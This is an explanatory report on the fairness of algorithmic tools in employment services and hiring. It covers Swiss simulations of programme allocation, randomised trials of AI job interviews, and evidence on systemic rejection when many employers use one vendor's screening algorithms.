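The data cover people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Zezulka and Genin kept only the German-speaking cantons, because the language regions assigned people to programmes differently. Someone who finds a job within weeks may never have time to start a course, so the group without a programme contains many people who found work quickly, which would make "no programme" look too effective. Zezulka and Genin therefore gave everyone in this group a hypothetical start date and removed the 5,076 people who had found work before it. They ran the simulations on half of the remaining 64,296 people.

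Long-term unemployment meant twelve consecutive months without work after the actual or hypothetical start date. The rate was 43.6% for women and 39.7% for men, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

Zezulka and Genin first estimated how each of six programmes would change each person's risk. They predicted the result from the person's record, then corrected the prediction using the errors for people who had taken that programme. The correction gave more weight to the types of people who rarely took the programme. The average effects differed greatly between programmes.

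| Programme | People in it, in the simulated half | Average change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer courses | 446 | −11.4 |
| Vocational training | 423 | −11.1 |
| Language courses | 723 | −5.3 |
| Personality training | 582 | −1.8 |
| Employment programmes | 321 | +1.8 |
| Job search programmes | 5,868 | +3.4 |

The two most effective programmes had only 869 places for 32,148 people. The largest programme, help with job search, seems to have kept people out of work for longer.

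Next, they built three risk scores. The first had no fairness constraint. The second was pushed towards demographic parity, which here means predicting long-term unemployment for equal shares of women and men. The third was pushed towards equal opportunity, which here means correctly identifying equal shares of the women and men who did become long-term unemployed. With the unconstrained score, the share predicted to become long-term unemployed was 11.6 percentage points higher for women than for men. The demographic parity constraint cut this difference to 4.1 points and the equal opportunity constraint to 1.9. All three scores were about equally accurate.

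Each score then determined the order in which people got places. The Flemish-style policy started with the highest risk. The Austrian-style policy started with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk and put everyone else at the end in random order. People went either to the programme with places left that had the best estimated effect for them, or to a random one. Zezulka and Genin chose these options as the best case and a poor case for how well caseworkers match people to programmes. They also repeated the simulation with up to five times as many places.

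| Policy and choice of programme | Places | Overall rate (%) | Gap, no constraint | Gap, demographic parity | Gap, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish, best | As in 2003 | 38.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Flemish, random | As in 2003 | 40.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Austrian, best | As in 2003 | 38.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Austrian, random | As in 2003 | 40.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Flemish, best | Fivefold | 34.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
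| Flemish, random | Fivefold | 38.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Austrian, best | Fivefold | 34.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Austrian, random | Fivefold | 38.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The overall rates in the table are for the unconstrained score, and the gaps are in percentage points. In every row, the unconstrained score leaves the smallest gap. With as many places as in 2003, the differences are small, and the equal opportunity constraint raises the gap above its original level by at most 0.2 points. With five times as many places, the Flemish-style policy nearly closes the gap with the unconstrained score but leaves most of it under the equal opportunity constraint.

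### Why equal predictions took places from women

The unconstrained score gave women higher risks on average because women were more likely to stay unemployed. Under the Flemish-style policy, this put more women near the top of the list for the best courses. The constraints made women's scores more like men's, which lowered them below women's actual risk and moved some women down the list. Women and men then got roughly equal numbers of places on effective courses, and both groups' rates fell by similar amounts.

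Suppose the group in the earlier example has 100 women, and add a group of 100 men whose risk is 45% without the programme and 35% with it. If 20 people from each group take part, the rates are 48% for women and 43% for men, a gap of five points. If the service then adds 30 places and gives them all to women, the women's rate falls to 45% and the gap to two points. If it instead gives 15 to each group, the rates fall to 46.5% and 41.5%, and the gap stays at five points. The average over both groups is 44% either way.

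The Swiss results follow the same pattern. For any given policy and number of places, the fairness constraints change the overall rate of long-term unemployment by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the figures do not support Zezulka and Genin's claim that the constraints also undermine efforts to reduce it overall. The constraints mostly change who benefits. With five times as many places and individually chosen programmes, the equal opportunity constraint leaves roughly 160 more women and 180 fewer men in long-term unemployment under the Flemish-style policy.

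Whether this is unfair depends on the goal being equal gains or equal rates. Without a constraint, that policy lowers women's rate by 8.5 points and men's by 5.5. With the equal opportunity constraint, it lowers women's rate by 7.4 points and men's by 6.5. Zezulka and Genin focus on the remaining gap because they regard it as a sign of systemic inequality, but they do not claim it is the only proper measure.

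The unconstrained Flemish-style policy with individually chosen programmes reduced the gap between non-citizens and Swiss citizens much more than it reduced the gender gap. Non-citizens had a long-term unemployment rate 15.8 points higher than Swiss citizens. The policy reduced this difference to 9.5 points with the original number of places, and to 4.6 points with five times as many.

The gains may also be smaller than estimated. The simulation uses the same estimates to assign people to programmes and to calculate how much they benefit. If the estimate for a programme is too favourable by chance, the simulation is more likely to choose that programme and will then count the error as a gain. Zezulka and Genin do not account for this uncertainty. The full sample included only 858 people in vocational training, so estimates of how well it works for particular types of people may be imprecise.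 The results with five times as many places also depend heavily on the assumption that programmes work equally well at any size.

The records are more than 20 years old, and the courses and the jobs they lead to may have changed. However, Swiss caseworkers still choose programmes at their own discretion, and women's higher rate of long-term unemployment persisted long after 2003. The simulation therefore addresses a problem that still exists, but it can't provide current figures for Switzerland or show what happened in Flanders.

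A twelve-month cut-off also ignores the quality of the job someone finds. JS would count as a success if she took a badly paid job after eleven months, but someone who waited fourteen months for a good job would count as a failure. Zezulka and Genin describe their approach as "rather paternalistic" because it ignores what unemployed people want. Many countries make participation in programmes a condition of receiving benefits, so a place that reduces someone's estimated risk may be one that they would have refused if they could.

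### Choosing by risk or by benefit

A course may help a person at lower risk more than a person at high risk. Suppose it lowers Carla's risk from 80% to 78% and David's from 50% to 38%. Ranking them by risk puts Carla first, although David's risk would fall by six times as much. The Austrian plan assumed that people with poor prospects would generally benefit little, like Carla.

The Swiss simulation did not support this assumption. When programmes were chosen individually, the Flemish-style and Austrian-style policies produced the same overall rate, and the Flemish-style policy left a smaller gender gap. The simulation only imitated the Austrian groups, but Eppel and colleagues tested the assumption more directly.

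They used a close copy of the AMAS model to sort people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before any such system could have influenced who got help. They then compared participants in four programmes with similar people who did not take part that month. The table shows how much each programme raised the share of participants in unsubsidised work three years later.

| Programme | Medium group (percentage points) | Low group (percentage points) |
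|---|---|---|
| Training from outside providers | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Subsidies for courses that people chose themselves | +5.7 | +6.5 |
| Temporary jobs in public and non-profit organisations | +4.4 | +5.6 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with all similar unemployed people | +18.3 | +23.9 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with people who found unsubsidised work that month | +1.0 | 0.0 |

Wage subsidies have two rows because some employers would have hired the same person without the money. The larger figures assume that no employer would have, and the smaller ones assume that all would have. Earlier research put the share at about half, which would still make the subsidies more effective for the low group.

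Only training from outside providers clearly worked better for the medium group. Moving the other programmes away from people with poor prospects would probably have reduced the total benefit. However, caseworkers had chosen the participants, and additional participants might gain less. The comparison also leaves out differences in cost. It still weakens AMS's main argument for giving less to the people who need the most help.

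An experiment in Kentucky led to a similar conclusion. The state required people with long predicted spells on unemployment benefits to use employment and training services. Eppel and colleagues report that the requirement shortened the time people spent on benefits and raised their earnings. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the predicted length of a person's spell was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them.

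Services can instead estimate how much each programme would benefit each person, as Zezulka and Genin did when choosing programmes. Compared with random choice, this lowered the overall rate by about 1.5 percentage points with the original number of places and 3.7 points with five times as many. An older Swiss study, which Eppel and colleagues review, also found that choosing by estimated benefit would have led to more employment than caseworkers' choices did. The caseworkers did about as well as random assignment.

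Using benefit to decide who comes first is more controversial. If better-educated people learned more from a course, they would get places ahead of people who needed them more. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* argues that there can be strong moral reasons to give priority to need instead. Zezulka and Genin's simulation uses risk to set the order and benefit to choose the programme. The two researchers now suspect that risk scores are unnecessary, and suggest looking directly for the allocation that best meets an explicit goal, such as low unemployment with a small gap between groups.

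### When services try it

All these forecasts require an estimate of how much caseworkers will use an algorithm's advice, which may be very little. In *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) gave a random half of the caseworkers in several Swiss offices a system that suggested the best programme for each client. The caseworkers were free to ignore the suggestions, and largely did. In a later experiment in Amsterdam, caseworkers learned which programmes worked best but did not use those programmes more. In Flanders, Ernst and colleagues found that the algorithm assigned only a small fraction of jobseekers to counselling.

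If caseworkers ignore the advice, P_after(d | a, x) stays close to its old value and the gap hardly changes, however fair the score is. If they follow it more often for men than for women, the gap could change in a way that one could not predict from the proposed policy alone. Zezulka and Genin therefore recommend building some random assignment into a new system, so that researchers can later check the forecast.

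Field evidence is still scarce, but *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports a French trial of a different kind of targeting, run with France Travail and involving 52,465 people. The researchers used earlier surveys to predict what was holding each person back, instead of only how long that person would be unemployed. One large group, whom they call pessimists, underestimated their chances of finding work, searched too little and were willing to accept low wages.

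Most online job-search advice encourages people to consider other occupations. For pessimists, the researchers designed a message that encouraged them to search harder and aim for better pay in the occupations they already had in mind, and told them what wages they could reasonably expect. On average, the message increased their search time by 0.9 hours a week and the lowest wage they would accept by 1.9%. Among those who had been searching little, the share who found work rose by 2.9 percentage points. Among those who had been willing to accept low wages, the chance of finding a job paying more than their original minimum rose by 5.3 points.

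The trial also tested the standard advice, which suggests other occupations to job seekers. People with accurate or favourable beliefs sent 11% more applications to advertised vacancies when they received the suggestions, but they were not measurably more likely to find work. Pessimists mostly ignored the suggested occupations, as the researchers had predicted, but the suggestions still improved their chances of finding a job. They instead sent more unsolicited applications to employers, and more of the jobs they found were fixed-term. A service that withheld the suggestions from pessimists because of the prediction would have denied them advice that helped them find work.

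## Randomised trials of AI job interviews

Researchers have begun to test AI job interviews by randomly assigning people to different versions, as Crépon and colleagues did with job-search advice. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) compared an AI voice interviewer with human recruiters for call-centre jobs. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI interview as the first screen for software developers. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied recorded interviews, in which applicants answer questions online with no interviewer present. Both recruiters and an AI tool scored the answers.

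### What random assignment can reveal

Suppose a firm tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between an AI interview and a human one. With enough applicants, the two groups will have similar skills, experience and prospects, so each group shows roughly what would have happened to the other if their interviews had been swapped. If more of the AI group have a job later, the AI interview is the likely cause.

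Comparing the two groups works only if the comparison includes everyone in each group. Even if the two groups of applicants started out alike, the people selected by one process may differ from those selected by the other. A higher employment rate among those the AI selected could mean that the process improved their prospects, or only that it selected people whose prospects were already good.

Even with random assignment, researchers can estimate effects only on outcomes that someone has recorded. To find out whether the benefits are fairly spread, they also have to estimate those effects separately for each group.

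| | Jabarian and Henkel | Aka and colleagues | Avery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance decided | Who conducts the interview | Whether an AI interview comes first | The format of the interview |
| Whose later jobs the researchers tracked | People the firm hired | About 3,500 applicants with LinkedIn profiles | 2,646 of 3,296 applicants, through LinkedIn |
| For how long | One month after starting | Five months after applying | Twelve months after applying |
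| Were rejected applicants included? | No | Yes, a sample | Yes |
| Comparisons between groups | Survey answers about gender discrimination | Drop-out by gender, and rankings by experience | Drop-out by gender, and scores by gender and race |

### Call-centre jobs in the Philippines

Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff for large American and European firms. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month, in a country where the minimum wage ranged from $125 to $260. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Of the eligible applicants, 40,103 were randomly assigned to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. The other 13,396 could choose between the two.

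The AI agent followed the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants in every group then took a standardised test. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer, so the trial tested AI only as an interviewer.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Extra people per 1,000 applicants |
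|---|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 10 |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 10 |
| were still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 8 |

In relative terms, the AI interview raised offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that the retention increase is 18% in the latest version of the study. Only 15% of the PSG recruiters who answered a survey had expected the AI interviews to lead to more offers.

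The table counts everyone in each group, so it shows a real effect on applicants. Being assigned the AI interviewer raised a person's chance of getting this job by about one percentage point.

The extra offers account for about two-thirds of the rise in job starts, and a higher chance that an offer led to a start accounts for the rest. In the human group, 65% of offers led to a start. At that rate, 6.3% of applicants in the AI group would have started work, instead of the actual 6.6%.

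Among people who started work, the two groups did equally well, with 82% of each still there a month later. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's university, reports that people who started work were 6% more likely to stay if they were in the AI group. That figure applies to people who accepted an offer, some of whom never turned up.

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI led to more offers because it collected more useful information. The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for recruiters, and recruiters gave its interviews higher scores. But recruiters ended about a quarter of their own interviews because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living near enough, while the AI ended only 7% of its interviews for this reason, so more of its applicants may simply have got far enough to be considered.

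The trial also changed who judged the interview. Recruiters assessed the people they had interviewed themselves, but those who assessed AI interviews had taken no part in the conversation. A firm could also have a second recruiter assess human interviews, and the trial can't show how much of the gain would come from that change alone.

The trial's main weakness for studying impact fairness is its narrow outcome. About 95% of applicants in each group were not in the job a month after it would have started, and the trial did not track what happened to them. An applicant whom PSG rejected counts the same whether they found better work elsewhere or stayed unemployed. The recruiters had no fixed number of places to fill, but their offices had monthly targets, so hiring from one group may have displaced some applicants from the other.

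The newest version, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Zhao and Wei note that performance records covered only some of the hires and that the three performance measures were based on different sets of workers. Productivity also counts as merit in Kasy and Abebe's sense, so it is weak evidence of whether the job was good for the worker.

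The evidence on gender comes from a survey of applicants. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% after human interviews to 3.30% after AI interviews, but only 14% of the people invited completed the survey. We also can't tell from these reports whether women gained as many offers as men did.

The firm's records could help answer that question, since they include gender and 60% of applicants were women, but even this trial would give only a rough answer. At its sample size, the estimated difference between the effects on women's and men's offers would have a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, slightly more than the average effect itself. An AI interviewer could therefore help one sex much more than the other without the trial detecting it.

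In August 2025, after the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's Chief AI Economist and a five-year extension of the research partnership. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

### Letting applicants choose their interviewer

In the third group, 78% of applicants chose the AI. The procedure may have encouraged this, because the AI agent phoned anyone who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked for a decision. Based on the published counts, about 9.2% of the group received offers, between the rates for the other two groups.

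People who chose the AI had lower average scores on the language and analytical tests, so an employer could infer something about applicants' ability from their choice. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants are strong and 50 are weak, and that 30 of the strong ones and 45 of the weak ones choose the AI. Only 40% of those who choose the AI are then strong, compared with 80% of those who choose a human. An employer who noticed this could mark down everyone who chose the AI, including the 30 strong applicants.

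Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a 2026 study by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi that explores this possibility. They used data from the trial to model how applicants choose and how firms respond. They measured workers' welfare by the employment rate and firms' welfare by the quality and retention of hires.

If firms ignore which interviewer applicants choose, workers gain and firms lose. Applicants pick the interviewer who will make them look better, so firms hire more people, including more who are poorly suited to the job. If firms draw conclusions from the choice without applicants realising it, firms and high-ability applicants gain while low-ability applicants lose. When both sides understand what the choice reveals, firms and high-ability applicants still gain slightly, but low-ability applicants remain worse off than under random assignment.

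Letting applicants choose the AI could thus harm those with the weakest prospects, including any who would rather talk to a person but expect to do better with the AI, even though the option seems to benefit everyone. These are predictions from a model, and the trial did not test all of them. Recruiters who worked remotely could not see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it, so they could not hold the choice against anyone. Jabarian and Reshidi also found in simulations that combining human and AI screening gave the highest total welfare, but some applicants could still be worse off.

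### Better finalists for a developer job

Aka and colleagues studied micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviewer asks applicants about job-related skills for 30 to 40 minutes, sets a short coding task and writes a report for recruiters. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1. The company keeps the details of its scoring secret, but an outside expert who reviewed 60 interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether an applicant had shown a given skill.

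One of the two experiments tested the value of the report. All 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, and the recruiter considering each one was randomly given either the résumé alone or the résumé and the report. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had seen reports. The manager passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted with a report and 29% of those shortlisted without one, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (standard error 8.5).

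The other experiment was for a single junior web developer post. The first version of the paper reports about 37,000 applicants, and the revised version 34,493. Of these, 25,536 were randomly assigned to the AI interview and 8,957 to an ordinary résumé screen. Each process supplied 35 finalists for a human interview, again with an interviewer who did not know how they had been chosen. Nineteen of the AI finalists passed (54%), compared with 12 of the résumé finalists (34%).

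This 20-point gap has a standard error of 11.8, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 40 points. The AI process also had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from, which would produce better finalists even if the interview provided no useful information. Aka and colleagues estimate that the larger pool explains at most 4.5 points of the gap.

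Both experiments indicate that AI interviews help recruiters find people who will pass a later interview, but neither shows that they help applicants pass. For the call-centre jobs, where we could include everyone randomly assigned to each process, 0.7 in every 1,000 applicants in the AI group passed the final interview, compared with 1.3 in the résumé group. The AI group's rate was lower only because the researchers gave each group 35 final-interview places regardless of size. When the number of places is fixed, a better way of picking finalists changes who gets a place but cannot raise the average applicant's chance of getting one.

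### Who had a new job five months later

Aka and colleagues later checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles to see who had started a new job. In the first version of the paper, about 23% of the applicants who had passed the AI interview had a new job, compared with 18% of those in the résumé group who had the highest possible résumé score. The difference was 5.9 percentage points before rounding, with a standard error of 2.9.

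This comparison is between people picked by two different processes, so it shows whom each process picks, not whether AI interviews improve careers. The revised paper drops the comparison and reports rates only within the AI group. Together, the figures from both versions suggest where the difference came from.

| Applicants | Share with a new job |
|---|---|
| AI group, did not complete the interview | 16% |
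| AI group, completed it and failed | 21% |
| AI group, completed it and passed | 23% |
| AI group, finalists | 41% |
| Résumé group, highest résumé score | 18% |

Only a quarter of the people invited to the AI interview completed it. Those who did were more likely to find a job than those who dropped out, even if they failed the interview, so those who finished seem to have been searching hard. The résumé group did not have to complete the interview and presumably contained both kinds of people. If a quarter of them would have finished it and had a 21% chance of finding a new job, and three-quarters would have dropped out and had a 16% chance, about 17% of the group would have found one, which is very close to the 18% in the table.

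Passing the interview seems to have made little difference to whether people found new jobs. The 23% rate for people who passed includes the 35 finalists, whose new jobs may include the one micro1 advertised. Without them, the rate falls to about 21%, the same as for people who failed. The whole difference between the AI's picks and the top résumés could therefore have arisen even if the AI interview changed no one's prospects except those of the few people who got the advertised job.

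A fairer test would compare all the applicants in the two groups. The closest available figures cover everyone whose profile the researchers collected. Among them, 17.5% of the AI group and 18.7% of the résumé group had new jobs. This comparison is rough because the AI sample included everyone who passed the interview, so it did not represent the group exactly. It gives no sign that being sent to an AI interview helped or hurt people's chances of finding work.

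LinkedIn profiles are also an imperfect record, because they rarely show pay, hours or job security, and some people don't update them. People who make the effort to finish a 40-minute interview may be more likely to keep their profiles current, which would exaggerate the difference between them and people who didn't finish. The researchers left out jobs with "freelance" in the title, although many developers earn income from freelance work.

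The one clear effect on applicants was the time the AI interview took. Those who completed it spent a total of about 4,170 hours. Aka and colleagues estimate that the process saved recruiters 78 hours, so applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved. Fabris and Dennis list the effort of applying among the harms under impact fairness, and here nearly all of it fell on people who did not get the job.

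Women were one to two percentage points more likely than men to drop out. Among people who completed the interview, those the AI ranked much higher than they had ranked on their résumés had an average of 2.7 years' experience, compared with 5.6 for those it moved down the most. The AI process therefore shifted opportunities towards people early in their careers. Aka and colleagues did not measure whether these people went on to earn more or stay in work longer.

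### Recorded interviews and AI scores

Avery and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the US in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned 2,535 applicants to a recorded audio or video interview, 94 to a live online interview with a person and 667 to no interview. The group with no interview shows how many people would have continued without one, a benchmark that the developer trial lacked.

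About 85% of applicants continued when there was no interview. The live interview lowered this by 17 percentage points and the recorded interview by 45, to about 40%. The recorded format put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. In a separate experiment, more than 600 people interested in the jobs responded to descriptions of the process. They thought recorded interviews were less fair than live ones, and they expected more competition because a firm can invite almost anyone to record answers.

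The drop in completion is an effect on applicants, unlike the gap between two sets of finalists. How much it harmed the people who dropped out depends on what other options they had.

Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 completed interviews. The AI scored women and applicants from underrepresented minorities (mostly African American and Hispanic people) higher than the recruiters did, and scored men and white and Asian applicants lower. A shortlist based on the AI's scores would have contained over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more underrepresented minority applicants than one based on the recruiters' scores.

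To see whose scores were more accurate, Avery and colleagues checked LinkedIn twelve months later and found profiles for 835 of the people interviewed. The AI's scores predicted whether someone had found a job, was employed and had reached a senior position at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, depended heavily on the first answer and clustered together, which made them less informative.

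The twelve-month follow-up is the longest of the three trials and includes people who dropped out or were unsuccessful. But it again tests how well the scores select people. A high score predicted a better job, but that doesn't mean the score led to it. Later employment also depends on other employers' decisions. If those employers discriminate, a tool could predict employment well partly by giving lower scores to people they discriminate against, although this tool's higher scores for women and minorities don't suggest that it did so.

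Drop-out lowered women's chances, while the scoring raised them. Suppose a firm invites 100 men and 100 women to a recorded interview, and 42 men and 37 women complete it, a gap close to the one in the trial. If the firm shortlists the same share of the men and women who finish, the impact ratio is 0.88 among people invited, but an auditor who counts only people who completed the interview would find a ratio of 1.0.

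In this example, drop-out lowers women's share of the pool from 50% to 47%. Given the size of the difference that Avery and colleagues found, using the AI's scores instead of the recruiters' could more than make up for that on the shortlist. But the extra places would go to other women, so a balanced shortlist would not help those who had dropped out.

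## One vendor, many employers: who is rejected everywhere

Each trial of AI interviews followed a single hiring process, but how much a rejection harms someone depends on what other employers do. A rejection does little harm to a candidate with two other offers, but much more to JS, whom most employers had already turned away.

Suppose three employers each reject half their applicants, and the same 1,000 people apply to all three. If the employers' decisions are unrelated, about 125 people are rejected by all three. If the employers use the same algorithm and cut-off, that number rises to 500. Each employer's records show 500 selected and 500 rejected in both cases, so an audit of one employer could not detect the difference.

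Employers' decisions can also agree more closely about one group than another. Suppose three employers each select half of the men and half of the women, giving each employer an impact ratio of 1.0. If their decisions are unrelated for men but identical for women, all three will reject one man in eight, compared with one woman in two. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) examines this possibility in theory. Closer agreement between employers' rankings makes the market as a whole more efficient, but inequality may grow if the rankings agree more closely about one group than another.

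Researchers call many decision-makers' reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop. Critics fear that it leads to systemic rejection, in which every employer a person applies to turns them down. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe Kyle Behm, a job seeker who was repeatedly rejected. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition.

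### From games to recommendations

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to follow real applicants across many employers that used one vendor's algorithms. The vendor, pymetrics, gave the researchers its records from December 2018 to December 2022 and had no right to veto their findings. The records cover 3,372,132 applicants, who made 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

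Employers sent applicants to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 short games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and altruism. For a given job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing that job from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a lower score meant "do not recommend".

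A high score therefore meant that an applicant played the games like the current staff, not that they would do the job well. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants, and the employers decided which of them to interview. Because each position attracted about 2,400 applications, Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers rarely considered applicants the models didn't recommend, and count them as rejected.

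Pymetrics reused a person's game results for any further application within 330 days, including applications to other employers. Twelve of the games were the same for every position. When two companies shared a model, anyone who applied to both got the same score twice. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 shared models, but few people had applied to two companies with the same one. Most of their findings therefore concern different models that used the same game results.

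### Adverse impact in total and by position

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported no adverse impact by the four-fifths standard in US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled all the applications. They then tested each position separately, as the guidelines intend, and counted only gaps that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

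| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rate, all positions pooled (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
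| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The percentages of positions exclude positions where too few applicants had stated their race. Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps. Suppose a model for a warehouse job recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants, while a model for a finance job does the reverse. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the pooled recommendation rate is 50% for both groups.

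Reversals that large were rare in the pymetrics data, where only 4 of 877 positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. Dilution probably mattered more. If nine positions of equal size have a ratio of 0.92 and a tenth has 0.65, the average is about 0.89, which conceals the problem at the tenth.

The models had no information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone living in poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The models also learned from employers' existing staff, who may not have been very diverse. Bana stresses that the study has no causal evidence on this point. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial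 disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

These figures cover only screening decisions, not what happened to applicants afterward. They are also not a count of possible violations of US law, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and many lived outside the United States.

### Rejected every time

To measure systemic rejection, Bommasani and colleagues grouped people by how many positions they had applied to and calculated the share in each group who received no recommendations. They compared this with the share they would expect if the decisions were independent. For a person who applies to k positions, the expected chance of rejection from all of them is

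(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where s₁ is the share of applicants that the first position recommends, and so on. Averaging this over everyone in the group gives the baseline. It amounts to replacing one person who applies to three positions with three random people who apply to one position each.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected for all ten. If each application had independently had a 42% chance of rejection, the average in the data, these rates would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The true baseline for independent decisions differs somewhat because some positions are more selective than others, but the observed rate was well above it for every number of applications.

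The two percentages are based on different numbers of people. About 35,700 people applied to four positions, and roughly 3,600 of them got no recommendation. Only 522 applied to ten, so the 4% represents about 20 people. The 84% of applicants who applied to just one position provide no evidence about repeated rejection. The measure also counts positions, not employers, so it would include someone whom the same company rejected four times.

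Black applicants had a lower recommendation rate, but Bommasani and colleagues do not report systemic rejection rates by race, so we can't tell from the published results how much more often Black applicants were rejected everywhere.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared groups by simulating hiring with language models. They had ten models from different companies choose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, varying one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a useful assistant. Post-training raised the systemic exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, mainly because the models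 had become less likely to choose older candidates.

Using different vendors may therefore not be enough to prevent systemic rejection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that language models tend to make the same mistakes, which could lead employers to reject the same applicants repeatedly. But post-training also made the models in Bone and colleagues' simulation better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience fitted the job, so the models may have agreed partly because they identified the same strengths.

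### Would applying more widely help?

Bommasani and colleagues wanted to know whether the people whom pymetrics models rejected every time they applied had simply applied for the wrong jobs, so they asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its other models. An algorithm gives the same result whenever it receives the same data, so the company could retest old applications, which would not be possible with hundreds of recruiters. It produced results for 939 people and 495 models.

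Even the person with the fewest recommendations got them from 52 models, or 11%. But nobody applies for every job, and some of the recommendations would be for jobs in the wrong country or line of work. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also limited each person to a more realistic set of models, made up of those that had assessed them and any that had assessed someone they shared a model with. This gave people an average of 145 models, compared with the 1.23 that had actually assessed them.

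They then drew models at random from each person's set. They had to draw at least 25 before the share of people rejected by every model drawn fell below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

The 0.1% figure is an average, so twenty-five applications would not be enough for everyone. If the person with an 11% recommendation rate applied to positions with 25 different models, chosen at random from the 495, they would still have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendations. They would need nearly 60 applications to reduce that chance to 0.1%, and each recommendation would only get them considered by an employer.

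### Weak applicants or a shared blind spot?

The baseline assumes that every applicant for a position has the same chance of being recommended. If some people are weaker candidates for most jobs, they will be rejected more often even when employers screen independently.

Suppose one-fifth of applicants have a 15% chance of passing any employer's screen and the rest have a 69% chance. The average is 58%, as in the pymetrics data. Suppose also that each employer makes its own assessment, so that one decision about a person doesn't influence the next. The share rejected by all four of four employers is then

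0.2 × 0.85⁴ + 0.8 × 0.31⁴ ≈ 11%

and the share rejected by all ten of ten is about 4%. These figures are close to the real ones, although the employers in this example share no algorithm.

The way people search for jobs could also have contributed. Someone who finds work after one or two applications usually stops applying, so people who send ten are more likely to have been rejected at first. The simulation avoids this problem because it tests a random sample of people, whatever happened to their real applications. But it does not control for lasting differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding about repeated rejection.

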